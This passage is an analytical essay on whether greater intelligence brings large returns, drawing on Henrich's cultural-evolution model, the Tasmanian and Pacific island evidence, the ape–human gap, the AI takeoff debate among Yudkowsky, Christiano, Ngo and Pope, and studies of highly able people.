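Henrich developed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians had also stopped making some things their ancestors had made. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone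 tools for every bone tool among those from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool among those from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 500 years later.

About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Men and women learned different skills, and children and old people were unlikely to take up new ones, so Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 people were learning any given skill from one another. In the model, 1,000 people can keep skills with an a/b of up to about 7.5. If contact with the mainland had previously given them 4,000 people to learn from, they could have kept skills with an a/b of up to about 8.9. Isolation should therefore have made them lose their most difficult skills but not the simpler ones. Henrich thinks this fits the evidence, because Tasmanian stone tools kept improving slightly while bone tools disappeared.

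Some archaeologists suggested instead that Tasmania's cold, wet climate made the missing tools not worth having. Henrich replies that Tierra del Fuego is as cold or colder, yet its people had bows, harpoons, fishing nets, sewn clothing and good canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and still exchanged ideas with their neighbours to the north. The Tiwi, who lived in a warm climate on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, had food-gathering tools about as simple as the Tasmanians'.

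Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account of Tasmania. They say that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters were all harder, and Tasmanians were still making them when Europeans arrived. If a shortage of learners had been the cause, the harder skills should have disappeared first.

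Henrich has a possible answer. He thinks the Tasmanians used some of their bone tools to make warm clothing. If they first lost the harder skill of making the clothes, they would have had less reason to make the tools. But the evidence for the clothing is indirect. Henrich and his critics also disagree about the Tasmanians' canoes, which he calls crude rafts and Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, but one archaeologist thinks the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals rather than from fishing. Bone tools did disappear from an isolated population, but the Tasmanian record is too uncertain to show that a lack of learners was the reason.

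The critics also dispute how people learn. In many small societies, children learn mostly from their parents. Vaesen and colleagues found that if children learned only from their parents, population size made no difference to skill. Henrich had considered a mixture, in which people copy the best person some of the time and their parents the rest. He calculated that this slows any change but does not affect the number of people needed to keep a skill.

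That result depends on his equation for the mixture, which assumes no average loss when children copy their parents. Suppose instead that they lose as much as they would when copying an expert, and that the spread of skill in the population stays the same. If people copied the best person half of the time, a skill with an a/b of 8 would then require about 2.8 million people instead of 1,670. The spread would probably widen when families passed on their own methods, which would lower the number, but the model is clearly sensitive to who teaches whom.

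Vaesen and colleagues also make a simpler objection, which is that people can practise. If a population that caught 100 fish a day with nets lost its best net-makers and caught only 90, the survivors could spend longer learning to make nets, or manage with 90 fish because there were fewer people to feed. They would not have to give up nets for a simpler method. Vaesen had been less critical in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), where he concluded that Henrich's model mostly held up under more cautious assumptions.

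### Islands, farmers and paper planes

One island is not enough evidence, so researchers have compared many societies. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) counted the kinds of fishing tools that people on ten groups of Pacific islands used around the time Europeans arrived, and the working parts in each tool. Matt Ridley explained in a newspaper column that a stick for prying clams off a reef had one part, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever had 16. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. The number of kinds ranged from 13 on Malekula to 71 in Hawaii, which had 275,000 people.

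In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern among 40 groups of farmers and herders. Groups with larger populations tended to have more kinds of tools for getting food, and more complex ones.

Mark Collard also worked on the 2016 critique, which found much less support for an effect of population size across all the studies. Vaesen and colleagues found eight tests that had compared population size with at least one other explanation, such as how risky the environment was or how often people moved. Only the studies of Pacific islands and of farmers and herders supported an effect of population size. In four of the others, tool complexity depended only on environmental risk. People who could starve after one failed hunt may have had more reason to invest in elaborate equipment.

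Even the results of the two favourable studies could be due to specialisation, which neither study controlled for. Larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time canoe-builder can learn harder techniques than someone who also has to farm and fish. People in large societies would then make better tools because they practise more, not because they have more experts to choose from.

Both favourable studies were of people who produced food, and population size may be harder to measure among hunter-gatherers. N in Henrich's equation is the number of people who learn from each other, which can be much larger than a single band if its members often visit other bands. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* (2023) reports simulations in which contact between groups sustained complex culture even where few people lived. Such contact might explain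 why a count of people predicts so little. It also makes the theory harder to test, because nobody knows how often most prehistoric groups met.

More contact between communities can sometimes lead them to lose knowledge. *Population structure drives cultural diversity in finite populations* models the small communities of Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, which mostly dealt with their close neighbours. In the model, communities further apart in the network together kept more of their knowledge. If everyone learns from everyone else, they may all adopt the same method and forget the alternatives. Muthukrishna and Henrich's list includes both connection and variety, but a society may have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

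*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) describes an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing planes made by one, two or four members of the previous generation. Those who saw more planes had better ones to copy, but the planes flew further over the generations only when each person had seen the work of one other. These chains did about as well as people who worked alone and learned from their own attempts. A follow-up analysis suggested that seeing several planes had overloaded the participants' working memory, so they were less able to pick out what was worth copying. The finding is tentative, but it suggests that the benefit of having more people to learn from may depend on how able the learner is, an effect that Henrich's equation leaves out.

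### What people lose when they work together

Yudkowsky argues that humanity wastes much of its brainpower. Seven billion brains, each with about 100 trillion connections carrying signals 100 times a second, would perform almost 10^26 operations a second. The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of about the normal size, so Yudkowsky infers that the same amount of computing could at least support seven billion von Neumanns who could read each other's minds, and that human civilisation achieves far less than they would. A machine might therefore need less computing power than humanity to compete with it.

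Yudkowsky lists where the rest might go:

- People communicate by speech and writing, so each listener has to rebuild an idea that the speaker already has.
- Every scientist spends years in school learning what others already know.
- Some professionals may contribute nothing important to their field.
- Scientists sleep, take time off and spend much of their working day on other tasks.
- Only part of a scientist's brain works on the problem at any moment.
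- Bureaucracies reject useful work or direct able people to unimportant problems.

Some of these losses are easy to estimate. A scientist who works 40 hours a week and spends half of that time on research does research for about 12 per cent of the week's hours. A machine that worked all the time would put in about eight times as many. But Yudkowsky gives no figures for most of the list. He suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as people effectively apply to a problem such as AI design. This is a guess that depends on multiplying many unknown factors.

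Machines might not avoid all these losses. Yudkowsky describes, with approval, Hanson's habit of asking why an obstacle that people face would not also apply to AIs. Most people are not scientists because somebody has to grow food and build laboratories, and machines would similarly need electricity, chips and repairs. Yudkowsky answers that an AI could support itself with a small part of its computing power, whereas a routine job takes up a person's whole brain. This answer is more convincing for one AI well ahead of its rivals than for many AIs that compete for the same work and drive down the pay.

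He also thinks that science gains more from an extra decade than from extra scientists, and he considers several possible reasons. Discoveries may depend on earlier discoveries, so people cannot make them all at once. Older scientists may have to retire before their colleagues accept a new theory. Organisations may have room for only a few people to do important things, which would explain why a company with ten employees can be as innovative as one with ten thousand, though he admits this is not very plausible. Universities may know how to produce people with doctorates but not good scientists, because much of the skill passes only from a few experts to those who work with them. Scientific skill would then be like a craft with a high value of a in Henrich's equation.

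Some of these explanations, such as stubborn colleagues and skills that are hard to teach, describe human problems. But if each discovery has to wait for the one before, a million copies of an AI would have as much trouble working in parallel as a million people. Yudkowsky accepts this, and also that more machines would achieve little if human scientists already work together about as efficiently as possible. He still mostly blames bureaucracy, but says the sociology of science is not his field.

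### Kasparov against the World

His best-known example of how poorly people combine their abilities is a 1999 chess game. Garry Kasparov, the world's best player, played over the internet against a World Team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part at least once. Four young chess stars suggested moves, another master gave advice, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. He said he had never put so much effort into a game.

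Yudkowsky observes that the World Team played far better than its best members could have done alone. But it still lost, even though 5,000 brains have 5,000 times as many connections as one. The players had to argue about each position in an online forum. None of them could give the others a copy of their skill, or analyse a position and then pass on their complete state of mind to a hundred others who would each examine a different continuation.

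After writing this, Yudkowsky learned that Kasparov had been reading the World Team's forum during the game, so Kasparov knew the team's plans while they did not know his. Yudkowsky added a footnote saying that this substantially weakened the evidence. He left out this qualification when he used the game again four years later in the MIRI reply to Chollet.

The game would be limited evidence even if Kasparov had not read the forum. It was a single game, and most of the voters were much weaker players than the people advising them. A vote gives every participant the same weight, whereas people who follow the most skilled player, as in Henrich's model, can ignore everyone else. The result therefore depends on the voting system as well as on the limits of speech. *What Makes Us Smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless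 mobs into wise crowds", but the World Team had only a few months to develop such institutions. Kasparov's own ability was also partly a product of cumulative culture, because he had spent his life learning from games that other people had played.

### Whether machines would need a crowd

A computer can copy software without error, so for machines that run the same software, *a* in Henrich's equation can be zero. One machine would then be enough to keep a skill, and a stored copy would preserve it even if no machine were running. This advantage comes from being digital and requires no more mental ability than a human has. People already get some of it from writing, which is one reason not to apply the numbers for Tasmania to modern science. But readers still have to learn what a book contains, and practical skills are hard to write down.

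Perfect copying produces nothing new, so the machines would also have to experiment. If they made random changes and kept the best result, their gains would grow with the logarithm of N, as people's do. Copies with the same training might tend to try the same things, which would make b smaller. They would be perfectly connected and copy perfectly, but they might lack the variety that Muthukrishna and Henrich consider just as important. To add variety, developers could train the copies differently from one another or keep some groups apart, like the villages of Rapa Nui.

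A more able mind could work out which changes were likely to help instead of relying on random ones, so its average attempt might be better than the method it started from. In the equation, a would then be less than zero, and a single mind could keep improving a skill without many other people's attempts to choose from. Henrich recognises that this can happen among people when a skill is simple enough for the typical learner to outdo the teacher. He thinks it rarely lasts, because within a few generations people have made all the improvements that ordinary experience suggests, leaving only the less obvious ones. More improvements would be obvious to an abler mind, so it would make more of them before it got stuck, though nothing in the human data indicates how many more.

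Such a mind might also be better at combining ideas. Human specialists each know a small part of what their society knows, so many possible combinations never occur to anyone. Suppose that 100 specialists know 100 ideas each and no two of them know the same idea. Each can consider 4,950 pairs of ideas, for a total of 495,000. A single mind that knew all 10,000 ideas could consider almost 50 million. Most of those pairs would be useless, so it would need good judgement to avoid wasting time on them.

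Machines would still have to decide which methods to copy. This is easy when a game or a rolling wheel produces a score, but Henrich points out that success often depends on several things. A hunter may bring home more meat because of better arrows, greater patience or knowledge of where the animals go, and a beginner who copies only the arrows may gain nothing. An AI could have the same difficulty with a research method that worked once by luck. If all its copies immediately adopted the method, a mistake would spread as fast as an improvement.

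## What the gap between apes and humans shows

The evidence so far comes from people with much the same brains, but mental ability itself changed between apes and humans. The human and chimpanzee lines separated a few million years ago. Yudkowsky puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, with different wiring, though common estimates of about 400 cubic centimetres for chimpanzees make it nearer three times. A few hundred thousand chimpanzees survive in the forests of Africa, while eight billion people live all over the world and twelve have walked on the Moon. If a modest change to the brain could make such a difference, another might make an equally large one.

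Humans also began to talk, write and live in much larger groups, so the gap between apes and humans is not a direct measurement of the returns to intelligence. Sceptics attribute most of the gap to those changes. A species may also be able to start sharing knowledge only once, in which case no later improvement to brains would bring as large a gain.

### What the growth of the brain shows

Yudkowsky thinks most of the improvement came from better wiring in the brain rather than greater size. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection. If a bigger brain had been enough, he argues, modern humans would have evolved much faster from *Australopithecus*, an upright ancestor with a brain little larger than a chimpanzee's.

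He also points out that humans did not need a brain a hundred times larger than an ape's. This counts only against extreme versions of the idea that intelligence always requires exponentially more hardware. A fourfold increase in brain size is two doublings, so if each doubling brings one step of ability, humans are two steps above apes. Nobody has a scale that could show whether the true gap is two steps or twenty.

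Yudkowsky draws a more ambitious inference from the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same work with 19 per cent. If more thinking were of little use, the brain should shrink and save the energy. But brains grew while their wiring improved. Yudkowsky concludes that better wiring made larger brains more worthwhile, so there were substantial returns both to more thinking and to larger brains.

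This is good evidence against sharply diminishing returns, but it can be explained without increasing returns. Suppose the benefit to survival grows with the square root of total thinking, which is brain size multiplied by efficiency. If the wiring becomes four times as efficient, the best brain size also becomes four times as large. Total thinking then rises sixteenfold, but the benefit rises only fourfold. If the benefit grew with the logarithm of total thinking, as in Yudkowsky's "fizzle", the best brain size would not change at all.

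The growth of the brain therefore counts against logarithmic returns if better wiring caused it. Henrich suggests culture as another cause. Once people had fire, tools and hunting methods worth learning, a brain that could learn them became more valuable, and bigger brains in turn let people build up more know-how. If culture made thinking four times as valuable, the best brain size would quadruple even with logarithmic returns. Fossil skulls cannot show whether better wiring or culture caused the growth.

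Brains also did not keep growing. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, and some living people have brains 25 per cent above the average without being superintelligent. Large heads make childbirth difficult, but Yudkowsky doubts that humans are right at the limit this sets, so he infers that selection for larger brains has not been strong in recent evolution. Weak selection is little evidence about what a larger brain could do for science, because selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, and scientific ability does not necessarily do that (von Neumann had one child).

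Yudkowsky sees the timing as another sign of steady returns. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, and another 1.8 million to get to modern humans. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the second interval should have been far longer. He recognises that these fossils are arbitrary markers and that selection may have come to act more strongly on brains, so he adds a mathematical argument. A mutation that increases its bearer's expected offspring by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole species, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so in a population of N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations, while one with a 0.3 per cent advantage has a 0.6 per cent chance and takes about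 8,750. So if the benefit of each mutation had fallen very far, the evolution of the brain would have almost stopped.

But the formula counts offspring and doesn't directly measure ability. Yudkowsky allows that small mental gains would bring large reproductive rewards if everyone wanted the cleverest mate, though he thinks one has to strain the evidence to find diminishing returns in human evolution. Culture could have had the same effect without any such preference, because in a group with language and fire, a slightly better learner can draw on everything the others know. Each mutation could then add less ability than the one before and still lead to just as many additional children.

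He also argues that if returns to intelligence had diminished, other species would have caught up with humans, just as many animals are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest. But several kinds of human lived at the same time until about 40,000 years ago, and the present gap is so wide partly because the nearest competitors died out.

### Gains that come only once

Yudkowsky argues both sides of the sceptics' case. Sceptics can say that humans went to the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but that there are far more humans and they communicate far better. The more of the difference that numbers and writing explain, the less is explained by better brains. The counterargument is that these causes depend on each other. Even if a device could copy skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, he thinks chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years.

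When two causes depend on each other, there may be no correct way to say how much each contributed. The table shows invented figures for a species' power over the world, where an ape's power is 1.

| | Knowledge mostly dies with each individual | Knowledge accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| Ape's brain | 1 | 10 |
| Human brain | 10 | 1,000,000 |

On these figures, a human brain multiplies power by 10 in a species that accumulates no knowledge and by 100,000 in one that does. Likewise, accumulating knowledge multiplies power by 10 in a species with an ape brain and by 100,000 in one with a human brain. Chimpanzees are close to the top left cell of the table, and people today are in the bottom right. No species has occupied either of the other two cells for long enough to study, so the real figures there are unknown.

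The sceptic can accept all this and still say that learning to accumulate knowledge was a one-time threshold, so better brains would not bring another gain like it. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed that threshold, because people share far less of what they know than AIs could by copying each other's skills.

Even so, the first small amount of sharing might have been worth more than all the rest. Yudkowsky has the sceptic argue that a thousand individuals who pass on 1 per cent of what they think can outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing, but that even if the thousand passed on everything, they could not outdo a hundred million who pass on 1 per cent.

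A different assumption reverses the result. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and the next retains a fixed share of everything known. The total eventually levels off at 1/(1 − share). Retaining 1 per cent instead of nothing raises it from 1 to 1.01, while retaining 90 per cent raises it to 10 and 99 per cent raises it to 100. In this model, nearly all the gain comes as retention approaches 100 per cent, so a species could be far past the point where culture began and still have most of the benefit ahead of it. An estimate that humans are 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the way to perfect sharing is therefore of little use without an account of how power depends on sharing.

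Yudkowsky uses the printing press to question whether speech was the one great threshold, since printing and the industrial revolution that followed seem to have brought even larger returns. Printing probably did help, but the steam engines of the industrial revolution came three centuries after Gutenberg, and China, which printed books long before Europe, did not industrialise first. The example supports the idea that better communication brings further gains, but it does not show how large they are.

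Another possible threshold is generality, the ability to grasp any idea. People can represent the number thirty-seven, but chimpanzees cannot. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* includes a theorem that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so there are no superintelligences. The theorem is inspired by a real idea in computer science, that one simple machine can imitate any other computer if it has enough time and memory. Yudkowsky replies that an immortal person could simulate von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape and still not understand linear algebra. An immortal mouse could in principle follow the same steps. The ability to carry out any computation is therefore much weaker than the ability to understand any idea.

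The sceptic has one better argument for a limit to generality. People can apparently understand every future technology they have imagined, so a mind with greater powers of abstraction might have nothing left to discover. Yudkowsky thinks this is weak evidence, and it is biased because people cannot list the technologies they are unable to imagine.

His general answer is that every gain happens only once, yet gains continue, just as nobody can invent the steam engine twice but people keep inventing. He can believe that humans crossed some thresholds, but not that such a young species has already crossed all the important ones. His view has some historical support. People got from the first farms to computers with much the same brains, so they needed little more ability than it took to get started, and it would be a coincidence if that were also the most ability that could be useful. This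 allows for better minds but doesn't indicate what they would gain.

### What animals can learn from one another

Experiments with animals show more directly what changed. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orang-utans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical tasks, such as finding hidden objects, comparing quantities and using tools, the children and the chimpanzees both got about two-thirds right. On social tasks, such as following a pointing finger or learning a solution by watching someone, the children got about three-quarters right and the apes about a third.

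If human brains had become better at everything, the children should have led on both kinds of task. The result suggests that the ability to learn from others develops early and that much of the rest of human intelligence depends on it, which supports the sceptics. But toddlers' brains are far from mature, and children develop well beyond chimpanzees as they grow up. The demonstrators were also human, which may have made the social tasks harder for the apes. The experiment cannot show how much better adult humans reason than adult apes, because human adults have had decades of culture.

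Some animals can also learn skills that they do not seem able to invent. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave two groups of chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a box of peanuts. To get a peanut, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, hold open a drawer, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None of the 66 chimpanzees worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned to do it. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Alice Bridges and colleagues tested bees on a two-step puzzle. Untrained bees failed to solve it in up to 24 days, but 5 of 15 bees paired with a trained partner learned how.

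These results weaken the idea that sharing knowledge is a threshold only humans have crossed. They do not show full cumulative culture, though, because the researchers supplied the invention. The animals preserved a technique they could not work out individually, but they did not improve it.

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman therefore propose a different distinction in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024). In their view, other species do accumulate improvements, but the process sooner or later stops. Human culture seems able to continue indefinitely, partly because people can plan and combine long sequences of steps. If they are right, the crucial change was at least partly in what an individual mind can do, so the brain deserves some of the credit. That change may still be unrepeatable, because a process that already has no limit cannot become open-ended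 again, though it could become faster.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano accepts that humans rose suddenly, but he thinks AI could improve more steadily. In a passage that Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he argues that evolution selected chimpanzees for leaving more offspring, not for making technology or passing on knowledge, and that individuals gained little from teaching the next generation. Easy ways of making an ape better at technology were therefore still available, and a few simple changes may have produced an enormous improvement. AI designers want useful systems from the start, so they should find the easy improvements earlier. Steady progress in Christiano's sense would still be very fast, with world output doubling within four years before it ever doubles within one.

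If he is right that apes have no technology partly because evolution did not select for it, then the gap between apes and humans does not show the effect of greater ability alone. An ape-level mind designed for engineering might be far more useful than a chimpanzee, and the step from that mind to a human engineer would be smaller.

Ngo gives rough odds for three explanations of why no other animal has anything like human culture. He puts 45 per cent on Christiano's explanation, that evolution did not directly select for the necessary skills, 15 per cent on those skills being too complex for animals to evolve, and 40 per cent on culture being of little use until a species is already good at other things. For example, if each animal copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill survives for an average of 10 transmissions, but at 95 per cent it survives for 20. A small improvement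 in memory or attention could then make culture suddenly worthwhile, and AI might have similar jumps even if its designers were aiming at usefulness throughout. One reader replied that catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house. Different skills would therefore become worth copying at different levels of ability, which would make the jump more gradual.

Ngo also doubts that designers notice every easy improvement. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. If researchers overlook an idea until computers are much more powerful, it could produce a larger jump than it would have earlier. Ngo gives a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to AI.

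In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Rohin Shah says that this overlooks the main issue, which is what evolution was selecting for. He compares evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it unusually fast. A graph of the student's progress in algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because the student had been working on physics. Ngo proposes a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expects those monkeys to advance more smoothly than humans did, while Ngo leans slightly the other way. Both are relying on intuition, because nobody is going to run the experiment.

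Neither answer would settle how much a smarter mind could do, because Christiano is arguing about how suddenly the gains arrive. A mind as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees could still be overwhelmingly more powerful, but in his view people would first be able to use many minds of intermediate ability.

Yudkowsky also thinks engineers should find intelligence easier to improve than evolution did, because they can picture a whole machine before building it. Evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, since half a wheel is of no use to an animal. Supposing that engineers take eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus*, he says he would be astonished if reaching the human level took another ninety. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to produce *Homo erectus* and less than two million more to produce modern humans. His argument assumes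 that engineers will find the same steps easy as evolution did. Chess programs surpassed people without resembling any stage of human evolution, and Yudkowsky accepts that engineers could match *Homo erectus* in a similarly peculiar way that would not help them go further.

### Learning that no longer dies with the learner

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human rise to the easing of a single bottleneck. (Some AI researchers use "sharp left turn" to mean a sudden and general jump in an AI's abilities.) Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost all of what they learn is lost when they die, and only small genetic changes carry over. Culture allowed humans to pass some of what they learned to the next generation.

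In his rough calculation, a brain updates itself twice a second for twenty years, making about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution takes one step per generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning enters the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The number is very uncertain, because nobody knows how one brain update compares with one generation of selection. But if they are even roughly equal in value, culture stays ahead unless it loses all but about a billionth of what people learn. Brains could therefore have improved gradually while their effect on the world suddenly grew.

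Pope argues that AI has no comparable waste to eliminate. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run rather than millions of short ones whose results they throw away. They train new models from scratch, but each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, recovering the computing power used for all the earlier models would add only about 11 per cent to the newest model's total. He still considers a rapid rise in AI possible if AI systems do AI research or collect their own training data, but he argues that human evolution is no evidence for it.

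That conclusion requires us to understand why humans advanced so far beyond other apes, and it isn't clear that we do. Many animals imitate their parents, so some knowledge already passed between generations before humans. Perhaps these older ways of learning could pass on only a fixed amount, which would give every generation the same small advantage, and human culture removed the limit. Or perhaps the decisive invention was symbolic language, which let people both pass on more knowledge and organise it in a new way. An AI could conceivably stumble on an equivalent invention. Language models also have a similar difficulty passing on knowledge, because what a model works out in one conversation is lost unless someone stores it.

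In his *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that if humans had taken millions of years to develop civilisation at a steady pace, everyone would have counted that as evidence against sudden jumps in AI. He concludes that the sudden rise that did happen must count as evidence for them. Pope replies that he would expect the human rise whether or not learning systems generally tend to jump, because the cultural bottleneck explains it.

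Mowshowitz is right that history is some evidence for a general tendency, but if Pope is right about the cause, it is very weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a general tendency that would have made a sudden human rise certain. If the rise had only a 5 per cent chance of happening without that tendency, observing it raises their estimate to 83 per cent. If it had a 95 per cent chance anyway, their estimate rises to only 21 per cent. A slow rise would have reduced the estimate to zero in either case.

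### One case, seen by its descendants

The human rise also comes from a biased sample, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe them. Yudkowsky summarises work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom on this problem with a story about lockpickers. Many of them try to open five locks in five hours, though each lock takes ten or even a hundred hours on average. Nearly all fail, and the lucky few who succeed will have spent about as long on the ten-hour locks as on the hundred-hour ones, so their times do not show which locks were harder. Similarly, the history of life on Earth could contain steps that almost never happen, and the time those steps took would not show how improbable they were.

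The story does imply that such steps should be spread over the whole available time. If there were five of them in five billion years, the chance that a particular one took less than five million years is about 0.5 per cent. Yudkowsky therefore thinks the route from ape to human was about as easy as it looks. The chance rises to about 5 per cent for the fifty million years or so since our ancestors were at the level of mice, and he calls a very hard step in that period improbable but not quite impossible. An extremely unlikely step before that need not be hard for engineers, who already have things, such as wheels, that evolution hardly ever finds.

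This answers the worry that the human brain was a freak accident, but one transition is not enough to establish a general rule. Apes and humans provide two points on a graph of ability against power, and many curves pass through both. The curve could keep rising at the same rate, flatten just above the human level, or get steeper. Brain size, wiring, language and group size all changed over the same few million years, so even the slope between the two points has no single cause.

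People compare apes with humans because they already know the outcome. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, yet elephants have no technology. Someone who estimated the returns to a larger brain by comparing humans with elephants would conclude that those returns were negative.

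## What differences among people show

Apes and humans differ in many ways at once. Comparing people with one another avoids some of this problem, because everyone has the same kind of brain and scientists in the same field can read the same books. If mental ability limits what people achieve, the most able people should achieve far more than the rest. Chollet thinks they don't, and he bases an argument about machines on this.

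### Exceptional people without exceptional power

In the essay MIRI replied to, Chollet argues that if people's success at solving problems depended mainly on their brains, those with IQs far above the normal range would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and "would take over the world", but they do neither. He therefore expects that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in today's world, would probably do no better than a clever person.

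Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who discussed the essay on his blog, agrees that people who changed history seldom did so by intelligence alone. He mentions William James Sidis, a prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and later drifted between clerical jobs. But he disagrees with Chollet about science, which he thinks has been speeding up. He expects that a simulated population of even average humans would make discoveries faster if it were larger and ran at a higher speed.

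The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered Chollet by citing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein, who solved problems that had defeated others, though none of them took over the world. Chollet treats discovery and power as if they went together, but power also depends on money, allies and office, and when one person has more of it, others have less. About 800,000 people alive today are in the top 1 in 10,000 for mental ability, and they can't all rule the world. The fact that none of them does is weak evidence about what they can discover.

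Yudkowsky's main reply is that humans occupy a very narrow range. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, and it did not run 10,000 times faster. Yudkowsky also thinks Einstein could not have had complicated mental machinery that other people lack. Suppose such machinery needed ten inherited parts, and half the population had each part. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection could rarely favour the complete machine. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species. He compares people to cars of the same make and model with slightly different engine sizes. On this view, the best human performance does not limit what other minds could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not limit humans.

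He adds that he can easily imagine a world in which a mind with a brain 100 times as large as von Neumann's, running a million times as fast, would achieve an enormous amount, while von Neumann was exactly as impressive as he was in ours. If von Neumann would have looked the same either way, we cannot tell from his career whether larger minds could do much more.

The argument from inheritance rules out new machinery, but small adjustments to the machinery everyone has could still have large effects. If people's brains are nearly alike and their achievements still differ greatly, small improvements must matter a great deal, at least near the human level. If achievements hardly rise with ability, Chollet has a better case. Psychologists and economists have measured the relationship between ability and achievement.

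### Ability within the top 1 per cent

In 1971, Julian Stanley of Johns Hopkins University started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 6,000 people from childhood. Most took the SAT, the American college entrance test, before age 13. Because the SAT is for much older students, it can separate very able children who would all get nearly full marks on a test for their own age. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) say in *Intellectual Precocity* that the top 1 per cent covers more than a third of the range of ability.

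Lubinski and Benbow divided over 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 per cent of ability, into quarters by their SAT scores and looked at their careers more than 25 years later. Those in the highest quarter were more likely than those in the lowest to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific publication or a very high income. Even the lowest quarter did better than the general population, in which fewer than 2 per cent of people have a doctorate and about 1 per cent a patent. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that more ability keeps helping, with no threshold above which it stops.

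Differences in achievement continue within the top 1 per cent. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) followed 320 participants who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, and found them pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate. A later follow-up found that 44 per cent had a doctorate, 15 per cent had a patent and 7.5 per cent had tenure at a research-intensive university. For 259 equally high scorers from a talent search at Duke University, the figures were 37, 9 and 4.3 per cent. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports that 4.1 per cent of two groups from the top 1 per cent had tenure at a major research university. The Duke group's rate was only slightly higher, but researchers had followed that group for about a decade less.

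Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) tested whether high scorers do well only because their scores get them into better universities, in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*. Among 1,586 participants, they compared only those with the same highest degree. Whether that degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, people with higher SAT scores before age 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Access to a degree therefore can't be the whole explanation. But researchers can't assign ability at random, so a child who scores highly at 12 may also have ambitious parents, good teachers or an unusual love of mathematics.

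Other research seems to favour Chollet. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, cite an analysis of many studies that found a correlation of only 0.19 between test scores and creative achievement in science, which means that differences in scores account for less than 4 per cent of the variation in achievement. The true correlation may be higher, because most of the evidence came from a questionnaire in which people reported their own achievements, and the analysis left out studies of gifted students.

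Even a weak correlation can produce large differences at the extremes. If ability and achievement both follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.2, someone at the 1-in-10,000 level of ability has about a 5 per cent chance of reaching the top 1 per cent for achievement, five times the average chance. So most exceptionally able people can have unexceptional careers, as Chollet says, even if more ability helps at every level, as Lubinski and Benbow say.

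Wai and Brown also looked for the threshold that Lubinski and Benbow reject, and found little consistent support for it. Several of the studies that reported a threshold had small samples, and its reported location varied from study to study.

### What a point at the Olympiad is worth

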